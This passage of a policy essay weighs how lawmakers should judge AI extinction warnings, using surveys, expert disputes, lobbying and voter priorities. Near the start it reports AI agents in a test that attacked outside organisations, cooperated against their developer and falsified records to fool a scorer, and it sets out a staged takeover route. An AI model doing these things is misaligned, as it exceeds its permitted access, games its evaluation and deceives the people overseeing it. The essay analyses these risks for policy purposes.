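On the day of the briefing, a coalition of advocacy groups sent the Senate a letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and in the next sentence concluded that the most advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had drawn a more careful conclusion, which follows from the evidence. In a letter that Solender quotes, they wrote that the incidents had removed doubts about whether AI agents could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure".

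Extinction would take more steps from there. Cotra describes a route in which agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw in newer models and eventually run the company, while governments come to depend on the agents' work. The table adapts this route and adds a final step, because a takeover would not necessarily kill anyone.

| What a member would have to accept | What the July incident adds | How it could fail |
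|---|---|---|
| Agents work together towards something their developer doesn't want | Strong evidence: hundreds did | They may have wanted only a good test score |
| They stay hidden inside the company | A little: they tried to falsify records, mainly to fool the scorer | Staff may catch them with ordinary security |
| Newer, more capable models join them | A little: agents helped one another at a cost to their own tasks | Developers may isolate or retrain new models |
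| Companies and governments hand them vital work | Nothing direct | People may become more cautious after a scare |
| They use that power to end humanity or permanently disempower it | Nothing direct | They may have no such aim, or people may stop them |

Specialists disagree even about the top row. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, a post on LessWrong, rejects the suggestion that the models were simply too obedient. It argues that they may have learned to seek whatever a grader rewards, but concedes that this isn't proven. The difference matters for policy because clearer instructions might fix excessive obedience but probably wouldn't fix a system that seeks a high score. On the second row, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws mostly old lessons from the incident, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code. Cotra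 would answer that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, and that later ones might.

Two senators could accept the top row completely, agreeing on everything that happened in July, and still disagree widely about the chance of the whole chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one thinks each of the other four steps has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, which makes the chance of the whole chain about 24%. If the other puts each step at 20%, the result is 0.16%, which is 150 times smaller.

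A busy senator could also misunderstand the warning, especially in an hour shared among three speakers. Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier. She was describing how far the agents' behaviour had moved, but a listener could easily hear a 50% chance of takeover. She also forecast that agents would become able to set up the hidden presence within the next six months. At least one reader on a specialist forum thought she was forecasting the takeover, and she added an explanation after readers asked questions.

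The April demonstration doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because it was about misuse.

### Does the attention last?

Political scientists call a sudden harmful event that draws attention to a neglected problem a focusing event. The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic pessimistic account in 1972, in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises what a solution would cost, and then gets bored. Congress's record on AI fits this fairly well. The Senate AI Working Group organised three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, including the first classified briefing for all senators that dealt only with AI. A closed forum with the heads of the industry followed that September (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). According to Raw Story, interest then faded until Mythos appeared, by which time much of what the senators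 had learned was out of date.

Oil spills are a more encouraging precedent. Congress had argued for over a decade about who should pay for them before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Thomas Birkland, who compared several kinds of disasters in the 1990s, found that such events matter most when organised groups are ready to use them. AI now has such groups, and there were draft bills before July. But supporters and opponents of nuclear power drew opposite lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the split between Trump and Sanders looks more like that disagreement.

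Solender claims more broadly that crises are when the two parties in Congress still cooperate, and cites three large laws passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. These examples fit the claim only loosely, since one is an infrastructure law and another is a gun law that followed a school shooting in Texas.

The opposite worry is that lawmakers will act too hastily. Britain's Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991 after a series of attacks, and the Act is still a standard example of bad drafting. Cruz raised a similar concern on 29 September, when he blocked Warner's attempt to pass a bill for an AI Safety Board without a debate in committee. He said Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His objection was reasonable,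 since the bill was so new that it had no number, although he also wanted any federal law to deal with state AI laws. The charge of haste is weaker against the Kill Switch Act because its sponsors had a draft before the incident, but that draft didn't quite match what then happened.

Lawmakers were still paying attention in December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes members preparing for the next Congress while the bills remain in committee, and quotes Sanders as saying that his colleagues are "beginning to wake up". New incidents and an election campaign probably helped to hold their attention.

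Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters in September that the Senate should return early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the subject afterwards. A legislature can wait for a cyberattack before acting because it can still repair the damage and pass a law, but it can't count on being able to do so if people lose control of an AI system.

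## How should lawmakers weigh experts who disagree about extinction?

In September 2026, a senator asking whether AI might kill everyone could find an eminent person to support almost any answer. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected estimates that include Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, considers catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, who are more worried than he is, so lawmakers can't decide whom to believe by looking at prizes. Although lawmakers can't check the science themselves,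 they can assess how good the reasons are for trusting each expert.

### The argument from authority

Campaigners who brief lawmakers often begin with the names of the people who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Written out, their argument runs like this:

1. Many eminent AI experts warn that AI could cause human extinction.
2. These experts are in a position to know.
3. So governments should act on the warning.

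Lawmakers can reasonably rely on experts. An MP who can't read a clinical trial is right to rely on the medicines regulator. But that regulator has a track record, and its experts mostly agree with one another.

Eminent experts have given the warning, but a list of signatories shows only how many people signed, not how many read the statement and declined. The experts may also have influenced one another. Christiano wrote his 2016 paper with Dario Amodei, who now runs the company where Coxon and Hubinger were working when they issued their warnings in September. Ten people who learned an argument from the same few papers provide less evidence than ten who reached it separately.

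Whether experts are in a position to know depends on the question. Machine-learning researchers know how developers train a network and why nobody can read its aims from the numbers inside it. Forecasting what a much more capable system will do is a different skill, and it is hard to acquire without the kind of feedback weather forecasters get when they see the next day whether they were right.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes an event some years ago where its author, an academic AI researcher, met both kinds of expert. The "futurists" based their predictions on very abstract frameworks, while the academics disliked speculation, partly because earlier researchers had promised too much and given the field a bad name. According to the paper, academics are still a little more cautious, but it is now very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't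 manage soon. Some academics expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but seem to live as before.

Expert authority is therefore good evidence for the claims about training, opacity, growing autonomy and the lack of a guarantee, but much weaker evidence for any forecast that AI will escape control and kill everyone.

To act on a warning, lawmakers have to decide how much risk society should accept and what it should give up to reduce that risk. Voters elect politicians to make that judgement, and no computer scientist can make it for them. A small chance of a very large loss can justify spending money, as it does with flood defences, but a lawmaker who fully accepts the warning still has to choose between research, testing and a ban.

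### Do the experts gain from the warning?

Company heads have an interest in making their product sound powerful, as some parliamentarians told ControlAI's advisers, so lawmakers should give less weight to what these executives say. The executives may still be right, since a company can exploit a real danger.

But people with less to gain say the same. García Martínez points to Hinton and to several members of OpenAI's safety teams who resigned after losing trust in the company. Current employees have also spoken out. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

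In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and asked the US government to help develop ways to pace it. Many signatories presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so a sales pitch is a poor explanation for why they signed. But the statement doesn't mention extinction, and an adviser who presents it as 1,171 more extinction warnings overstates what they signed.

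Most people in this debate have some stake in it. Safety nonprofits raise money from donors who fear AI, and academics compete for grants. LeCun, who thinks the risk is low, founded an AI company. The objection that extinction warnings are hype is a good reason not to rely on Altman or Amodei alone, but it can't account for everyone who is worried.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Surveys can show how widely experts hold a view. In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, using several versions of the extinction question. In one version, which Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among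 the 1,321 people who answered it, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

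The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, warns in the post *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. The categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, and human disempowerment add up to about 7%. Adding existential risk gives roughly 10%, close to the share for malicious use, though some answers fell into more than one category.

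Both teams have a point of view. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the 2023 survey, and that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Those objections are fair, but they present their own 3% as a "corrective" to the focus on speculative risks, so a lawmaker should be equally careful with it. The 7.6% response rate they report also includes everyone who started the questionnaire, and only 5.3% of those invited finished it.

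Neither survey is recent. The group behind the 2023 survey ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey seems to be the newest large one with published odds of extinction, and it came almost three years before AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test. Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Researchers could also favour this because of job losses or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure how many expect extinction.

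### Why the experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why experts' estimates differ. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements. Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews.

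Answers tended to cluster around two views. In one, AI is a tool that people can control, future systems will have no goals of their own, and someone can always switch them off. In the other, advanced AI is an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The camps overlap more than this division suggests. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

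One of the safety concepts was "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea behind Russell's warning, that staying switched on helps with nearly any goal. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which misstates the result.)

Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

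Field thinks some experts are sceptical because they haven't encountered the arguments. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. A few respondents may also account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. At most about ten were safety researchers, mostly recruited through the fellowship that funded the survey, and they were both very familiar with the concepts and very worried. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they worry because they know less about the technology.

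Field's survey included an experiment that might have helped to separate these explanations. Respondents read one of four texts, assigned at random. One was an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the case for concern, and another was a news article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's arguments should have shifted opinions. They hardly did, and the small changes could have been due to chance. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, and a short excerpt can't convey much of a complicated argument, so the experiment doesn't rule out Field's interpretation.

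Lawmakers should ask sceptical witnesses to explain why some colleagues expect a capable AI system to resist being switched off, and then to say where that reasoning fails. A witness who can do this has considered the argument and rejected it. Witnesses who believe in the risk should have to do the same with the strongest objection to their own view.

### What a probability of doom means

People in the field use "p(doom)" for a personal estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but nobody can calculate p(doom) this way because there are no past AI extinctions to count. Hinton, who gave a figure of 10% to 20% in August 2026, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Scribner.

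The estimates also refer to different events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest. The panel thought 18 of 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. However, the threshold for catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion, which is far short of extinction.

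| Who | What might happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Delphi panel, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Dario Amodei (Scribner) | "Catastrophic outcome" | No date | 10–25% |
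| Neel Nanda (The Jerusalem Post) | Extinction | No date | At least 10% |

A briefing that put the panel's 21.5% beside the researchers' 5% would make fear of extinction seem to have quadrupled. Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise experts' beliefs, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

These numbers still have some use. One witness might say "unlikely" and mean 20%, while another means one in a million, and giving numbers would reveal the difference. Numbers can also show when a disagreement doesn't matter. A senator who would support mandatory testing at a 1% risk doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. The senator would do better to ask each witness whether the risk is above or below 1%, what the number covers, and what evidence would change their answer.

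### The International AI Safety Report

Governments expected to need help with conflicting experts, so at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit they agreed to commission a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Its second edition came out in February 2026. Bengio chaired it and led a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

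Reviewers of the International AI Safety Report could suggest changes but not impose them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the writers had full discretion over the text, which makes no policy recommendations and doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government or individual contributor. An adviser would therefore be wrong to tell an MP that 30 countries endorse the report's conclusions. The countries listed for its panel include China but not the United States, and some members of Congress may hold that against the report.

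A suspicious lawmaker could point out that the chair signed the extinction statement and that his institute helped run the secretariat. The contributors' range of views is some reassurance. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers, but so was Arvind Narayanan. He and Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group, argue that AI is a "normal technology".

Loss of control gets about eight pages, as one of eight topics in the chapter on risks. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of early 2026 weren't capable of causing it. The July break-in came five months after publication, so a lawmaker who quotes that judgement should give its date. The text notes disagreements as they arise, including over whether the scenario is plausible at all, and has no separate chapter for dissenters. This suits a reader who wants to know the range of opinion, but makes it harder to identify and question the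 people who hold the minority view.

Bengio and colleagues explain why waiting for experts to agree is itself a choice. Acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They call this an "evidence dilemma".

Few politicians seem to cite the assessment. Peter Kyle quoted the first edition in Munich, and ControlAI's advisers mention it in briefings. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, so it has official support, but their colleagues may not have read it.

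### Distraction and regulatory capture

Some critics think lawmakers shouldn't spend any time on the question of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarises their case that speculation about the future distracts society from discrimination, lost privacy and weakened labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues agree that policymakers should concentrate on risks that already concern the public. Critics could also point out that the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm in its first edition but dropped them from its second to focus on risks at the frontier of AI, partly because a United Nations panel is to cover broader concerns.

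Reading about existential risk didn't make participants in the British and American experiments less concerned about immediate harms. But the participants didn't have to divide up a committee's timetable, and a legislature that spends an hour on superintelligence can't spend that hour on faulty benefit decisions. In practice, immediate harms have mostly crowded out existential risk. The House of Commons science committee and the Canadian senators both listed the existential threat last. The argument that existential risk distracts from immediate harms would be stronger if a legislature had dropped a bill on those harms to deal with extinction.

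Other critics see the warnings as a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing at frontier companies, let the government block dangerous training, and make companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

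The worry has a sound economic basis. In a hypothetical case where compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Exempting small developers helps, but a growing company would then have to pay the full cost just as it became a serious rival. Leach's study of Senate hearings also gives some reason to think that senators get their ideas about regulation from the industry.

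But Amodei's plan would also burden Anthropic. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most, and no company gains an obvious advantage from letting officials stop its training runs. The critics' allies may have interests too, because AI companies and their investors can profit from having no rules. Lawmakers can handle the charge of self-interest by asking whom each clause would burden and whom it would keep out of the market. If the answer is bad, they should change the clause. The charge has no bearing on whether AI could escape control.

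### What a fair short briefing would say

An adviser with five minutes can't cover all of this, but can be honest about the uncertainty. Something like this would do:

> Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and any percentage you hear is a personal judgement. Developers can't yet guarantee what their systems will aim at, and this year AI agents in tests attacked real organisations. Experts disagree about whether far more capable systems would try to escape control, whether people could stop them, and how soon this might matter. In a large 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, and some put it far higher. In a 2024 survey, only about 3% named it as their greatest worry. Both surveys were done before this year's incidents. You have to decide how much risk is acceptable even though the odds are unsettled, and waiting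 has risks too. You can believe the warning without supporting my organisation's bill. This is who funds us, and this is the best-informed person I know who thinks we're wrong. I hope you'll speak to them as well.

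## Why do economic promises weigh more with lawmakers than warnings?

A lawmaker can fully believe a briefing on extinction risk from AI and still spend the week trying to attract a new factory. Jobs and investment arrive in a particular place, usually within a few years, and a politician can claim some of the credit. Extinction would affect everyone, but nobody knows whether or when it might happen, and no politician could prove having prevented it.

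### The sums for one MP

Suppose a company offers to open a site in an MP's constituency and employ 500 people there within a five-year term. The MP can help the company through the planning process, attend the opening and put the number of jobs on a leaflet.

Suppose the MP also believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next 20 years, and that the risk is the same every year. The chance of surviving all 20 years is then 90%, and the chance of surviving a five-year term is the fourth root of 0.9, or 97.4%. The risk during the term is therefore about 2.6%. A British constituency has roughly 100,000 residents, so the expected number of deaths there (residents multiplied by risk) is 2,600. Across 650 constituencies it is 1.7 million, which hardly anyone would accept in exchange for 500 jobs.

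Parliament can't remove the whole risk, because most frontier AI companies are in other countries. But if a British law removed 1% of it, that would prevent about 17,000 expected deaths in Britain during the term, or about 26 for each of the 650 MPs if they share the credit equally. That is a lot of lives for one person to save by voting, and it doesn't include people abroad.

The MP still gains almost no votes by supporting the law. It raises the chance that voters see no catastrophe before the next election from 97.4% to 97.43%. Voters can't observe that difference, so they have no reason to reward the MP for it. And if AI caused human extinction, no voters would be left to punish an MP who had opposed the law. The 500 jobs do win votes. If each job pleases two voters and a tenth of those switch to the MP, the MP gains 100 votes, more than the 15-vote margin by which Labour won the London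 seat of Hendon in 2024.

In a 2009 paper, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Voters also have more chance to learn from floods than from AI catastrophes, because floods happen often.

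How large the MP thinks the risk is depends on whose estimate they believe. Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction above 10% within ten years. Most of the national security specialists in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put it below 1% within 50 years. The table spreads each risk evenly over the years the estimate covers.

| Belief | Risk within five years | Expected deaths in one constituency |
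|---|---|---|
| 10% over 10 years | 5.1% | 5,100 |
| 10% over 20 years | 2.6% | 2,600 |
| 1% over 50 years | 0.1% | 100 |

The expected deaths in the bottom row are about a fiftieth of those in the top row, but the MP gains no votes in any of the three rows. Better evidence about the probability would therefore matter much less to an MP who thinks only of the next election than to one who votes on conscience.

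Few members are that cynical. They have families and convictions, and a committee chair or a minister has far more influence than one vote in 650. Peers never stand for election, and the exchanges about superintelligence in January 2026 took place in the House of Lords. But peers also have more freedom to choose their subjects than an MP whose staff are busy with constituents' problems.

The sums also depend on voters rewarding only results. Voters who cared enough about the issue could reward a lawmaker for trying to reduce the risk, whatever the result.

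### Support and salience

Salience is the weight voters give an issue when they vote or contact their representative. It can be low even when support for a policy is very high, and the polls campaigners show lawmakers mostly measure support.

García Martínez reports that in ControlAI's poll with YouGov, 87% of respondents wanted developers to have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, more than the 79% who supported a UK regulator. But few people would tell a pollster that companies should be free to release a product they can't show to be safe, whether or not it uses AI.

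The AI Policy Institute, which wants public oversight of AI to reduce the catastrophic risks of superintelligence, polled likely American voters in January and February 2026. Its *New Polling* (2026) covers 2,830 voters in ten closely fought House districts and 3,969 in eight states, most of them with competitive Senate races. In both polls 81% preferred "regulatory guardrails" on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation. In the states, 55% were concerned about AI's risks and 19% were excited about its potential for growth. "Guardrails" is an appealing word, and voters who wanted only labels on faked videos could have chosen it as easily as those who feared extinction.

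Pollsters with no stake in the subject have found similar support. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from late September, in which 91% considered AI guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The second result is more useful because the question mentions a drawback, though respondents could easily assume it would fall on somebody else.

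Americans cared much more about the cost of living than about AI. In October AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran, and 35% AI. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that about eight in ten registered voters polled by AP-NORC put lowering the cost of living among the highest priorities for the next Congress.

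Far fewer voters chose AI when they could pick only one issue. In an October NBC News poll, 3% called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the November election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI had driven 1% of votes, the lowest figure for any option (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

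These results don't necessarily conflict, because a voter can call several things a major factor but name only one as the most important. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, but people who want a crackdown may still vote on the price of food.

CBS News found in exit polls that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A Republican lawmaker who ignored their opposition would have lost few of their votes over it.

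Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes the best case that the issue was salient. Almost nobody would have named data centres as the top issue in 2024, so 3% is a rapid rise. Voters' main complaint about data centres is that they may raise electricity prices, so some of the anger could be counted under the cost of living.

None of these questions mentioned extinction. The 35% in the AP-NORC poll could include people worried about their electricity bill, their job or their children's use of chatbots, so a member of Congress would be wrong to read it as the share of voters concerned about loss of control. The rankings also cover only American voters, and British voters may order their concerns differently. An MP who sees only the 79% and the 87% learns about public support but not how much the issue matters to voters compared with others.

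### Growth plans and the race with China

Ministers have their own reason to think about AI in economic terms, because growth pays for public services. In January 2025 the UK government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations of its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, including "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster. At the same time, it announced that three technology companies would create 13,250 jobs. A minister can use that number in a speech, and MPs can ask how many of the jobs will come to their area. Kyle's warning in Munich a month later about losing control of AI included no comparable number and no date.

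On 13 November 2026, EU leaders met in Dublin for their first in-depth discussion of AI, which the news agency Xinhua reported as a discussion of competitiveness. Von der Leyen told them that Europe was planning seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. She said Europe would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

In Washington, the economic argument usually comes with an argument about China. *What Washington Says About AGI* found that most members of Congress have US-China relations in mind when they speak about AI. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to treat the rivalry as the only thing that matters. Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America falls behind in the race, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

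If the United States slows down and China doesn't, Americans lose jobs and military strength, and someone builds the dangerous system anyway. This is a serious argument against one country pausing alone, but it assumes China would carry on regardless. An agreement that each side could verify would weaken the argument.

It also depends on an American system being safer than a Chinese one. That is plausible for misuse, because a hostile government might well use a powerful AI against the United States. But Orpheus's objection still applies to loss of control. Winning the race doesn't help if the winner can't control the system either, and rushing gives developers less time to learn how to control it.

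Lawmakers who fear both Chinese dominance and losing control of AI have to compare the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance from 40% to 20% but raises the chance of losing control from 3% to 6%. Racing is then the better choice only if loss of control would be less than about 6.7 times as bad as Chinese dominance, because the 20-point reduction is about 6.7 times the three-point increase. Lawmakers who agree on every probability can still vote differently if they disagree about how much worse loss of control would be.

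The China argument is also convenient for politicians, because it lets them present a factory in their district as a matter of national security. It appeals to voters as well. In the House districts that the AI Policy Institute polled, 69% of respondents gave priority to keeping AI out of enemies' hands. Export controls on chips can satisfy that wish without changing how American companies develop AI.

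### When economics works against AI

Economic concerns don't always favour the companies. Mills reports that on 3 November 2026 American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement, though Reason counts two exceptions. Republican and Democratic areas voted in much the same way, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the discussion Mills describes.

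People complained about electricity bills, water and damage to the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups, they called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". The last complaint is a problem for any politician who hopes to take credit for jobs. When participants heard that data centres help to run Netflix and satellite navigation, some replied that those services already worked well enough.

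Candidates noticed voters' anger over data centres. Democrats who had taken a hard line on them won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks the anger also helped Democrats win control of Congress. It is hard to know how much it helped, because Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, found that voters preferred Democrats on almost every issue, including the economy. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because their opponents had turned against data centres too.

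Opposing a data centre offers a politician the same advantages as the 500 jobs. The building would be local, utility bills would rise soon, and a member who helped to block the project could take the credit. So voters do reward caution about AI under the right conditions, but this caution is about where companies put their computers. Blocking one data centre doesn't prevent a company from training the same model in the next county.

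Unemployment is a more personal concern. In 2022 and 2023, the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey already expected their communities to lose jobs to AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, told the same panel that young union members in Michigan feared taking on debt to learn a skill, only for AI to eliminate the work. Persily had heard similar worries from Stanford students, including good programmers. Mamo thought voters felt they were losing control of a world that was changing too fast, and weren't angry about "any one very specific thing" that AI was doing.

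Politicians have little to offer these voters yet, while an AI company can make a specific promise, such as 500 jobs. Mamo admitted that policymakers had no strong set of answers, and said a rule on layoffs caused by AI would be hard to enforce because someone would have to show that AI was the cause.

### What the companies tell lawmakers

Technology companies also make the economic case in person. Several British parliamentarians, especially MPs, told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks.

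US law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million combined, according to Transformer. Not all of that money went on AI, since Meta and Google also lobby on matters such as privacy and competition. The four companies' total of $48.5 million is slightly more than the Office of Technology Assessment would cost at its old size in today's dollars, and company briefings now fill part of the gap that the office left.

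A company briefing can mislead even if everything in it is true. A lobbyist who accurately describes a product, jobs and a Chinese competitor gives a lawmaker three reasons to go faster. The lawmaker would have to look elsewhere for the reasons for caution, and nobody in the office has time to do that.

In 2024 Politico described a lobbying campaign that may have changed what two important members of the House said about catastrophic risk. IBM and Meta loosely led the campaign, with help from Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

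In 2023, Ted Lieu said that the most advanced AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that being scared of frontier models was not enough to legislate on, because "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, had been talking to IBM and its allies for months. Obernolte called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". He said his colleagues had become more realistic about AI, and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

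Politico's account suggests that the lobbying caused the change, but the two men may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Both had heard from many other people by then. Lieu was asking for a mechanism, as a lawmaker should, and the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 doesn't give one. Obernolte's remark is less impressive, because he was rejecting the film version of the risk, while Russell's argument involves no robots and no evil intent.

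The shift didn't last, at least for Lieu. *What Washington Says About AGI* quotes him saying in July 2025 that "we are now entering the era of AI agents", and on another occasion that AI could "destroy the world, literally". By July 2026 he was sponsoring the Kill Switch Act. Transformer reports that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier models, nearly 270 pages long, in June 2026. If lobbying did change what Lieu and Obernolte said in 2024, later events changed it again.

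### Campaign money in 2026

Unlike lobbyists, who can only persuade, campaign groups can threaten a lawmaker's seat. In American elections, much of these groups' money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI industry super PACs wanted to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them.

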